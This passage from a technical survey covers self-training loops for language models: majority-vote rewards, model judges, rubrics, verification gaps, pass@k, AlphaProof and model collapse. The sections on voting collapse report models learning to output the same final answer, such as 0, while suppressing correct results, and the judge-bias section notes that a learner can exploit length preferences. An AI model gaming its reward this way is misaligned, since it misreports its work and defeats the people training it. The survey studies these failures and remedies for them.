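
### R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, built a complete training loop on majority votes. Two copies of a base model become a proposer, which writes mathematics questions, and a solver, which answers each question ten times. If p is the share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one, the proposer's reward is:

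1 − 2|p − ½|

The reward is 1 when five of the ten answers agree, 0.6 when seven do, and 0 when all ten do. It measures agreement rather than accuracy because the training loop has no correct answers to compare against. The system also subtracts a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch.

Suppose the solver answers 42 five times, 36 three times and two other numbers once each. The proposer earns the full reward and 42 becomes the label. If the correct answer is 36, training will discourage the three attempts that got it right.

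In each round, the proposer trains and then writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps those on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers agree, and the solver trains on them with GRPO. Huang and colleagues note that the lower limit also removes many ambiguous questions, because the solver's answers to those tend to disagree. The table shows average test scores before training and after three rounds, with Absolute Zero's results for comparison.

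| Starting model | Mathematics, R-Zero | Mathematics, Absolute Zero | General reasoning, R-Zero | General reasoning, Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 → 49.9 | 46.4 | 26.3 → 31.2 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.6 → 53.7 | 52.7 | 32.0 → 34.5 | 34.4 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 → 29.3 | 27.2 | 7.5 → 11.1 | 16.0 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 → 38.5 | 36.6 | 11.7 → 23.0 | 18.4 |

R-Zero did better in mathematics than Absolute Zero with all four models, even though Absolute Zero checks every answer by running code. But R-Zero practised mathematics and Absolute Zero practised programming, so this doesn't show that votes are as good as execution. A fairer comparison is with the same four-billion-parameter model trained on human-labelled mathematics problems, which averaged 50.6 on the seven mathematics tests. R-Zero came close, averaging 49.9 without being given any correct answers.

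The labels got worse as training went on. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each round and treated GPT-4o's answers as the truth. They also gave all three sets to the solver from the end of the first round:

| Questions from | Labels that were correct | Accuracy of the first-round solver |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 79% | 59% |
| Round 2 | 69% | 53% |
| Round 3 | 63% | 47% |

The same solver did worse on each new set, so the questions were getting harder, and harder questions produced worse labels. The proposer's reward encourages this because it is highest when the vote is close, which is when the vote is least reliable. Absolute Zero's proposer also looks for hard tasks, but the computer's output is just as reliable for hard programs as for easy ones.

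A second check, with Gemini as the referee and 500 questions, found label accuracy of 71%, 56%, 49% and 42% over four rounds. Accuracy fell in both checks, though the levels differed. The model's mathematics score peaked at 49.1 in the third round and dropped to 46.5 in the fourth. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a later run of 15 rounds in which accuracy peaked in the fourth round and then declined.

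Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the decline. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to decline when 71% of its labels were still correct, while the four-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49% of its labels were correct. Sharing one set of weights between the proposer and solver did more obvious damage. Label accuracy fell from 63% to 33% by the third round, and the model's scores declined after the first round. The team suspects that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

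*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds some human data to R-Zero's loop. The proposer is given a few human examples, and the solver trains on medium-difficulty questions from both the human and the generated sets.

### Why many wrong labels do little harm

A model can improve even when a third or more of its labels are wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes this to batch training, which adds up the gradients of all the questions in a batch and makes a single update to the parameters they share. In batches of 64 or more, a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore has little effect, even on its own question, unless many wrong labels push the parameters in the same direction.

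When gradients are summed over a batch of B questions, the part shared by correct labels grows in proportion to B. Errors in unrelated directions partly cancel, so their sum grows only as √B, and the correct signal outweighs them in a large batch. Errors that share a direction also grow in proportion to B, so a larger batch doesn't help the signal outweigh them.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by rewarding the same set of answers in different ways and comparing the direction of each resulting update with the one from true labels. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 an unrelated one, and a negative value means that the update points partly the opposite way. (The figures correct for sampling noise, so an estimate can come out slightly above 1.)

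| Reward | Answers misjudged | Cosine with the true update |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, some flipped at random | 20% | 1.01 |
| True labels, some flipped according to length | 20% | 0.29 |
| True labels, more flipped according to length | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Model trained to score answers | No error rate | 0.98 |
| Length of the answer | No error rate | −0.42 |

The length-based flips marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as correct. They ruined an update that random flips at the same error rate left intact. Majority voting's errors behaved like the random flips in this model and four others.

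Training on true answers still worked better in the end. After 20 training steps, the team tested a four-billion-parameter model on 500 mathematics problems. A single answer from the model was right 24 percentage points more often after training on votes, and 26 points more often after training on true answers. The majority answer among 64 attempts was right on 74.7% of problems before training, 77.2% after training on votes and 84.5% after training on true answers, so training on votes had mostly sharpened the model, making its single answers match the majority answer more often.

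The model did learn something more. Among the 134 hardest problems, the majority answer was wrong on 66 at the start and became right on 13 of these, about three times as many as drawing new samples would produce by chance. The run did not train on any of these problems, so the model must have improved on them by learning from other problems. Such training may therefore also help with the three hopeless questions in the earlier example.

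All of these training runs used one model from the Qwen family, which improves even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Wilson and colleagues also expect voting to fail where a model makes the same mistake on many questions. For example, a false belief about a disease would produce the same wrong label for every simulated patient with that disease.

### Learning to agree on a fixed answer

A model can also acquire a shared error during training. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on existing mathematics problems, using the most common of its own 32 answers to each problem as the label. On two of three problem sets, its best results matched those from training on true answers. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy rose just as fast at first, peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed.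 Accuracy also collapsed on one of the easier sets when training continued for longer.

The model's reward jumped just as its accuracy fell. It had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to every question. This earns the maximum reward, because 32 identical answers always agree with their own majority. In Go, this would be like letting two copies of a program decide between themselves who had won.

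*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows output from a smaller model trained on science questions. Asked how much sucrose a solution needs, the model correctly works out 68.4 grams and then gives 0 as its final answer. It also derives the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answers 0. Both answers earned the full reward, and training had taught the model not to report results it could still work out.

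A model that habitually answers 0 makes the same error on every question, so by Wilson and colleagues' reasoning the errors should add up across a batch instead of cancelling out. Wilson and colleagues' runs were far too short to reach the stage at which Shafayat and colleagues saw the collapse.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Stop training when accuracy peaks on a small set of labelled problems. Holding out 1% of the training set was enough to find the peak.
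- Train only on the easiest third of the problems, which the frequency of the majority answer can identify without labels. This delayed the collapse and brought the results close to those of training on true answers.
- Take the labels from a frozen copy of the starting model. The learner then can't change a label by changing its answers.

Frozen labels kept training stable and gave results similar to ordinary voting's. They may still have a drawback, because Wilson and colleagues found that labels from a frozen model produced much less of the correct update than fresh votes of similar accuracy. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports another remedy, a method that uses rephrased versions of each question as well as the original. It remained stable with three other Qwen models, while performance under ordinary voting fell sharply.

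### A filter that runs the code

These remedies mostly change where the reward comes from or when training stops. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the data gate, the filter that controls which generated tasks enter training, matters more. Its experiments use one model in both roles and one of Absolute Zero's task types, predicting what a short Python program will print.

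The gate runs each program twice and admits it to training only if both runs finish and print the same output. When the gate is off, every response in a readable format enters training.

The solver's reward for each answer is based either on the true output or on agreement, which is the share of its 16 answers that match that one. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver fails more often, as judged against either the true output or the output the proposer claimed.

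The team repeated all the experiments in a small artificial language with 15 operators and two variables. Every valid program in the language returns a single whole number, and the model can't have learned the language in pretraining. The table shows final accuracy. Before this training, the model scored about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the artificial language.

| Gate | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python | Artificial language |
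|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Proposer's claim | True output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

All three versions learned with the gate on, and access to the true output added only four points in Python. All four versions trained with the gate off collapsed in Python, for two different reasons.

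A solver rewarded for agreement among its own answers learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were correct. In Python, the gap between its agreement and its actual accuracy reached almost 1, the maximum, within about 200 steps. The same failure occurred in the artificial language, so it isn't specific to Python.

A solver rewarded for predicting a program's true output failed in Python because the proposer filled the training data with programs that have no single predictable output, such as ones that print the elements of a set in an order that changes from run to run. Such programs can't exist in the artificial language, where the solver stayed close to its starting level.

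Pu and colleagues also report that, with the gate off and a solver rewarded for agreement, training in Python collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used the true output. They call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They think such a proposer writes cleaner programs, for which the solver's answers converge most easily. The evidence is thin because it comes from one pair of runs. In the artificial language, the version whose proposer had access to the truth finished higher, at 0.38 versus 0.18.

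To find out how strict the gate has to be, the team took the version with no true outputs in either reward and let through, or "leaked", a set share of the programs that failed the check. Python accuracy was 0.674 with no leak, 0.668 with a 5% leak and 0.651 with 20%, then fell to 0.004 with 40%. An average over several kinds of test did not show the collapse, since at 40% it was 0.329, just above its starting value of 0.313. The training data showed a problem at a lower leak rate. With a 5% leak, the gap between agreement and real accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44.

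In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. By step 500 accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 when the gate stayed strict. Oddly, the late leak did much more harm than the same leak from the start, which may mean that results vary a good deal between runs.

Even with a strict gate, progress stopped late in training, when fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the training data. Pu and colleagues think the proposer had run out of new problems of suitable difficulty, and they suggest adding outside tasks from time to time.

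They conclude that the filter, not the reward, determines whether self-play is stable. The experiments support a narrower claim, because this filter runs the code and so provides the outside check that the reward used to provide. Even when neither reward used a true output, execution guaranteed that nearly every question had exactly one answer. R-Zero's filter only counts votes, so it can't guarantee this. An equivalent filter would be hard to build for a simulated hospital, since no program can run a patient's record and confirm that it points to a single disease.

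### The biases of model judges

Majority voting needs answers that a program can compare, and two good essays are never identical, so developers often use a language model to judge essays, advice and conversations. Yu and colleagues tested nine such judges on 150 pairs of answers in which the worse answer looks better. The worse answer is longer in 50 pairs, has neater formatting in another 50, and sounds more confident or professional in the other 50. The judges compared the pairs both with and without a rubric, a list of requirements that a good answer should meet. The table shows how often three of the judges picked the better answer, first without the rubric and then with it.

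| Judge | Length | Formatting | Tone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.62 → 0.78 | 0.50 → 0.76 | 0.50 → 0.70 | 0.54 → 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.28 → 0.74 | 0.50 → 0.82 | 0.36 → 0.75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.56 → 0.76 | 0.46 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.94 | 0.50 → 0.84 |

Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored well below the 0.50 expected from random guessing, and chose the longer, worse answer in 70% of the length pairs.

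These figures are weak evidence of how often the judges err on ordinary answers, because the pairs come from a larger set that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, selected partly for misleading features of this kind. But a learner trained on a judge's verdicts is likely to find such features, because they raise its reward. An assistant trained with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge could get a higher reward by writing longer answers, whether or not they were better.

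Larger batches also don't remove the error from a preference for long answers, since it favours length on every question. In Wilson and colleagues' test, the update based on the scoring model still had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true update. However, the test used answers from before training, when the learner had not yet adapted to the scoring model's preferences.

### Whether rubrics bring human judgment back

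Rubrics helped every judge that Yu and colleagues tested, but GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 still chose wrongly in a quarter of the pairs. Yu and colleagues do not say who wrote the rubrics, which matters because *RubricBench* found that judges were 27 percentage points less accurate with rubrics they wrote themselves than with human ones. For the human rubrics, two experts independently wrote yes-or-no requirements for each task without seeing any answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Generating more rubrics did little to close the gap. Models checked explicit instructions well but often missed unstated needs, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

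On this evidence, good rubrics do bring back human judgment. A rubric written for one task is close to a human label because, like a reference answer, it is attached to that task by a person and can then be used to grade any number of attempts. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that physicians wrote and weighted the rubrics in HealthBench, the test of medical conversations. A proposer that invents 8,000 tasks per round would need 8,000 such rubrics.

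Automatically generated rubrics can also depend on earlier judgments. *OpenRubrics* (2025) has a model derive rubrics by comparing a preferred answer with a rejected one, then discards any rubric inconsistent with the recorded preference. If people supplied the preferences, their judgment reaches the learner through the rubrics.

A general rubric needs much less human work. The Guide in Bailey and colleagues' experiment used one short set of criteria for every generated theorem. This was possible because the Guide only had to judge whether theorems were relevant and clearly stated, while Lean checked the proofs. A general rubric for medical advice would also have to cover correctness.

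Rubrics also have the weakness that Silver and Sutton see in human prejudgement. An answer earns no extra reward for being better in a way the rubric's writer didn't foresee.

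## Whether each round teaches anything new

A reward can show which of a model's attempts was best, but it doesn't produce a better attempt than the model can make. In AlphaGo Zero, search found better moves than the network chose on its own, and a language-model system needs a substitute for that search.

### Four substitutes for the search

The simplest substitute is to sample many answers and favour the ones that pass a check, as GRPO does, but this doesn't show which step of a failed attempt went wrong.

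Tree search evaluates partial answers as well as complete ones, so it can abandon a bad attempt early and use the remaining compute on others. It works best where a program, such as a proof checker, can compute the exact state after each step.

Longer reasoning lets a model try an approach, notice a mistake and start again within a single answer. In principle the model could then learn to give the improved answer straight away, as AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its search. But *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work showing that a model can't always learn to do without step-by-step computation like this. It can more easily learn to match the best of many separate attempts in a single attempt. Models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero therefore still write out their reasoning after training.

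Unlike the other three, feedback from the environment can contain facts the model didn't have, such as an error message or the contents of a cupboard. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, 2026) trains a model, the reflector, to use such feedback. A second model, the actor, attempts a batch of three or five tasks in a simulated house or a small grid world. The reflector reads the transcripts and rewrites the actor's instructions. Its reward is the actor's average score on a second attempt at the same batch with the new instructions.

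In the tests, the actor faced types of tasks that the reflector had not trained on. The trained reflectors did better than an untrained one on most of these types. The actor's weights never changed, so all of its improvement came from the rewritten instructions.

### How much a check can add

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define a measure of what a model can gain by filtering its answers. Let J(f) be the average score of model f, and let J(f, g) be the average score of the answers that remain after a verifier g has filtered them. The generation–verification gap is:

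gap = J(f, g) − J(f)

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and the verifier accepts 80% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 32 correct and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the accepted answers are correct, a gap of 24 points over the model's original 40%. If the verifier accepted 80% of both kinds, the gap would be zero. For self-improvement, the check must favour correct answers over the particular mistakes the model makes. This is a more exact condition than the common one that "checking is easier than producing".

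If training brings the model's score to within ε of the filtered answers' score, the model improves by at least gap − ε, where the gap is how much higher the filtered answers score than the originals. With no gap, training the model to copy the filtered answers doesn't improve it.

Song and colleagues had models check their own answers, then used those checks to filter the answers. On trivia questions, a model with 72 billion parameters was right 41.5% of the time, and filtering added less than a third of a percentage point. This makes sense because recognising the right answer requires knowing the same fact as producing it.

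On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, a model with seven billion parameters gained nothing from checking its own solutions, even though checking only requires looking for repeated numbers. The 72-billion-parameter version solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering raised this by 17 points. Song and colleagues suspect that models see plenty of checked mathematics in pretraining but very little checked Sudoku.

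When the generator and verifier were varied separately, a stronger verifier widened the gap, while a stronger generator narrowed it because its remaining errors were harder to spot. When models trained repeatedly on their own filtered answers to school mathematics problems, the gap almost disappeared within two or three rounds, regardless of model size.

A tool can reopen the gap. For example, a few lines of code can check any Sudoku solution perfectly, however weak the model is. With an exact checker, the gap on a given problem closes only when the model always solves it or never does. This fits Chen and colleagues' survey of 1,250 papers on self-improvement, which found that loops achieve the most with formal checkers and the least when they rely on a model's own assessment.

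### Sharpening as a mathematical problem

A model that learns only from its own judgement gets no new information about the world, but it can still improve. Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model recovering knowledge that it has but can't easily use.

A model's knowledge can be hard to reach if the model always picks the most likely next word. Suppose it begins its answer with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time. After "A", three endings are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 20%. After "B", one ending has a probability of 90%, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. The model would start with "A" and give a 20% answer, even though the "B" answer is more probable overall.

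Huang and colleagues define sharpening as any process that moves a model toward the answers it scores highest itself. In their theory, the score is the logarithm of the probability that the starting model gives to the whole answer. They prove three main results:

- The number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to the average of 1/q, where q is the probability of the model's top answer to a question. If q is one in a thousand, the learner needs on the order of a thousand samples just to see that answer once.
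- Sampling many answers and training on the highest-scoring one is close to the best possible method among those that only sample from the starting model and read off probabilities.
- A learner that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes get by with fewer samples. This requires the answers to share enough structure for one attempt to be informative about others.

All three results concern the answer the model prefers, which may be wrong, just as a majority vote may be.

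An outside verifier removes that problem, but the learner still has to produce a correct answer before the verifier can accept it. Researchers therefore disagree about whether reinforcement learning with a verifier teaches models anything new or only makes them better at finding solutions they could already reach.

### Success in at least one of many attempts

The usual way to test this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, then:

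pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Success rate per attempt | pass@8 | pass@128 | pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 12% | 64% |
| 2% | 15% | 92% | 100% |
| 10% | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |

A model that solves a task 2% of the time will usually solve it at least once in 128 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 50%, the model becomes far more useful, but the table is not evidence that it has acquired a new ability.

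Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@128. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After training, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average single-attempt accuracy rises from 2% to 45%, but its average pass@128 falls from 92% to 50%.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one or a few attempts. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points with 128 attempts. In a separate training run, pass@1 on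 the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

With so many attempts, a base model might guess the right number despite bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at least one solution was sound for 24 of 25 such problems. The curves also crossed in programming, where guessing is hardly possible because an answer has to pass a set of tests.

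On the 2024 AIME contest, the trained model solved almost no problems that the base model couldn't. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, which suggests it could have written them, but this check used only two problems.

A seven-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts k. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitation brings in new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning stays within the base model's range. They suggest that better exploration, or an environment that an agent acts in over many steps, might help reinforcement learning go beyond that range.

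### Puzzles the base model never solved

Experiments on unfamiliar tasks have given the opposite result. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested a four-billion-parameter model on a family of artificial puzzles. The model failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles, so its average success rate was probably below 0.03%. After training in several stages, it solved all of them. The paper also describes ProRL, a prolonged form of reinforcement learning, which expanded what a model could solve in letter puzzles that it had initially been weak at.

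Other experiments test whether a model can learn to combine skills it already has. In Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, a model had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Each solution can be drawn as a tree, in which every branch is a smaller calculation. After reinforcement learning, the model could handle more numbers than it had been given in training, as well as tree shapes it had not seen. It learned balanced trees first and stayed unreliable on some deep, lopsided ones.

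In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had learned two mathematical skills separately almost always failed on problems that needed both. Accuracy also stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy.

*Select and Improve* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Its models learned to do algebra exercises and then to chain them, so that the result of one became the input of the next. Reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on chains of three to five parts if the initial training included some two-part chains. Without them, it didn't help at all, even though the model had all the separate skills. This conflicts with an earlier experiment by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had.

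Training on combined tasks seems more reliable than training on separate skills. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on pairs of linked problems improved on chains of three. A four-billion-parameter model averaged 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after training on the original problems, and a 30-billion-parameter model averaged 78%, compared with 58%. These averages over eight attempts don't show whether the untrained model could already solve the chains occasionally, which would take many attempts to measure. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that training on the separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks. This favours training agents on whole workflows over drilling them on one tool at a time.

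### When sharper steps become a new ability

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that a long solution succeeds only if every step does, so small improvements in each step multiply. Training that only makes existing steps more reliable can therefore bring a practically impossible task within reach. If a task has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the task about once in 70,000 attempts, and its pass@128 is 0.2%. If training raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model succeeds in 7.7% of attempts, and its pass@128 is almost 100%.

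*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reconciles the conflicting results through differences in the tasks tested. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model's only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, while most of the positive results come from artificial tasks that it hardly covers.

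### New measurements in 2026

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can gain new abilities even while its pass@256 falls. If a model solves a problem once in eight training attempts, its estimated success rate is 12.5%, which implies a pass@256 of almost exactly 100% on that problem. More training on the problem can't raise that figure, but it still concentrates the model on fewer kinds of solution, which can leave it unable to solve other problems.

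Researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model for 20 epochs on about 7,500 mathematics problems. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number.

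The team then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. GRPO learns nothing from such a group, but this version gave each failure a reward of −1, which made the sampled mistakes less likely and left more probability for other answers. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. A refined version, which gives most weight to problems with few or no successes, produced these results:

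| Model | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| Trained with GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Trained mainly on unsolved problems | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

The gain on AIME is only three problems out of 30. On two other tests, the refined method matched the base model's pass@256 or exceeded it by 0.2 points. These results are better evidence that training can preserve existing abilities than that it adds many new ones.

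Other work supports the sharpening view, at least for short training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved each one within 64 attempts, and 23.5% of its individual attempts succeeded. Much of the benefit of short training came from putting answers in the right format, though longer training also improved reasoning modestly. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined a model's internal activity and found that training changed which answers the model gave, but not how it represented arithmetic errors.

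### What would separate the two readings

A convincing test would need far more attempts from the base model. A model that fails a problem 256 times in a row could still have a true success rate of about 1%. At a rate of 0.1%, it would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. A problem that becomes "solvable" after training may have gone from 0.1% to 2%, or the base model may have failed it by chance. Sampling the base model a second time would show how many problems go from unsolved to solved by chance.

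Researchers should also count the problems gained and lost separately, because they offset each other in the average. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the problems that the base model solved and the trained model lost. It distinguishes preserving rare correct solutions, making common ones more reliable, and discovering new ones. Ordinary training rewards all three in the same way. Losses matter especially in a training loop, because the model can't learn in the next round from solutions it no longer produces.

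The test tasks should also be new to the model, and researchers should measure how reliably it performs each step separately. If it can do every step but almost never completes the whole task, an improvement probably comes from better reliability or from learning to combine the steps. If it learns a necessary step that it couldn't do at all before, sharpening is no longer a plausible explanation.

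Even so, no value of k can fully settle whether training taught a model something new. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts it would eventually write almost any proof. Likewise, a Go player who moves at random has about one chance in 10²⁴⁰ of playing a particular winning sequence of 100 moves. AlphaGo Zero learned something new even though its untrained network could have played those moves. An ability should therefore count as new if the model could not have shown it before training in a practical number of attempts. By that standard, reinforcement learning can teach new abilities, as the artificial puzzles show, but short training on familiar mathematics mostly makes existing abilities more reliable.

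### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for formal mathematics, is the closest analogue of AlphaGo Zero among systems built on language models, and it writes its proofs in Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes its method.

In AlphaProof, the state consists of the available assumptions and what is left to prove. An action is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, so shorter proofs score higher. A network with three billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A tree search tries these tactics in Lean, using a formula much like AlphaGo Zero's.

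The search had to change because a Go position has a fixed list of legal moves, while a tactic can be almost any text. The search now samples tactics from the network, and samples more of them in promising positions. It also had to handle tactics that split a goal into several parts. AlphaProof has to prove every part, so the search concentrates on the one that looks hardest and values the position by its longest branch.

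Every game of Go starts from an empty board, but AlphaProof needs theorems to train on. DeepMind collected about a million problems written in ordinary language and used a Gemini model to translate each one into Lean multiple times, which produced about 80 million formal statements. The model correctly translated 60% of a representative set of 50 Olympiad problems. A mistranslated problem can still be useful for training because it is a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

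The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and then on 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. In the main training stage, it tried to prove or disprove the translated statements and learned from its successful attempts. A scheduler took the place of an opponent. It favoured statements that were new or that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and it allowed more search after failures. This stage took about 80,000 TPU days, or 219 years on one of Google's AI chips. Translating the problems took another 100,000 TPU days.

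AlphaProof's published results also suggest that training can add new abilities, because it seems to have learned something that more search alone wouldn't have found with any practical amount of computation. By the end of training, it could solve about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 search simulations, while earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with vastly more search. If training had only made the search faster, the earlier versions should have caught up when given enough search, as the base models did in Yue and colleagues' study. The comparison isn't exact, because a tree search is not a set of independent attempts.

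For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues to learn after it has received the question. A Gemini model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases and possible intermediate results, and AlphaProof trains on them together with the original. The table shows how its success rate on past Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, depends on computation:

| Method | Computation per problem | Problems solved |
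|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% |
| Search | 12 TPU hours | 43.7% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU days | 53.9% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU days | 58.3% |

Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof needed two to three days for each solution, far longer than contestants get. It solved neither of the two combinatorics problems.

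Hubert and colleagues note that contest problems draw on a fixed stock of mathematical concepts, but research also requires inventing new ones. Their system could not practise this because it was rewarded only for proving or disproving statements it was given.

*AlphaProof at the IMO*, an essay on a personal website, reports that a version of Gemini called Deep Think and a system from OpenAI both reached gold-medal scores at the Olympiad in July 2025. AI systems have since solved open research problems in 2026. But we can learn little about self-generated training from these results unless the developers publish how they trained the models, because large amounts of human mathematics, reinforcement learning and extra computation while answering could each account for much of the success. AlphaProof remains more informative because its published method lets readers separate some of these contributions.

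## Decline and drift over repeated rounds

A model can improve in the first few rounds of a training loop and then lose the gain in later ones. Researchers often call any such problem "collapse", but the word covers several different changes, and a test that detects one can miss the others.

| Change | What happens | What would detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | The trained skill stops improving | Accuracy on new tasks of the same kind |
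| Loss of variety | The model writes fewer kinds of task or solution | A count of distinct solutions, or pass@k with many attempts |
| Loss of other skills | The model gets worse at things it no longer practises | Tests in subjects outside the loop |
| Drift in behaviour | Habits change that the reward doesn't measure, such as refusing dangerous requests | Tests of those habits |

A model whose performance has plateaued can still be losing variety. In the overtraining experiment on 7,500 mathematics problems, pass@1 barely moved after the fifth epoch, while pass@256 fell by almost five points. The trained skill itself can also decline, usually after a plateau.

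### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

A bell curve can lose variety when it is repeatedly refitted to its own samples, even without any reward or faulty check. Suppose we draw 100 numbers from a curve with mean μ and variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean), and use their mean m and their variance to define a new curve. We then discard those numbers, draw 100 more from the new curve, and repeat the process.

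On average, the new curve is slightly narrower than the old one. The variance of the numbers x around their own mean is:

average of (x − m)² = average of (x − μ)² − (m − μ)²

The first term on the right has an expected value of σ². The second is the squared error of the sample mean, which has an expected value of σ²/n for n numbers. The expected variance after one generation is therefore σ²(1 − 1/n), and after t generations it is:

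σ²(1 − 1/n)ᵗ

With 100 numbers per generation, the average variance after 100 generations is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. A typical run ends lower, at about 13%, because a few runs that keep a high variance pull up the average. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n in the variance formula removes the loss on average, but a typical run still falls to about 36%.

Rare values disappear fastest. In the original curve, about one number in 44 lies more than two standard deviations above the mean (the standard deviation is the square root of the variance). Once the variance has fallen to 37%, if the mean hasn't moved, only about one in 2,100 lies above the same point.

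But the mean does drift, because each generation's mean differs from the previous one by a random amount and nothing corrects the difference. After 100 generations, it is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation from where it started. Sampling error thus causes both a loss of variety and drift in a random direction.

In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this process in language models and other generative models and called it model collapse. They trained each generation of a small language model on text written by the previous one. Unlikely content disappeared first, and later generations wrote increasingly poor and repetitive text.

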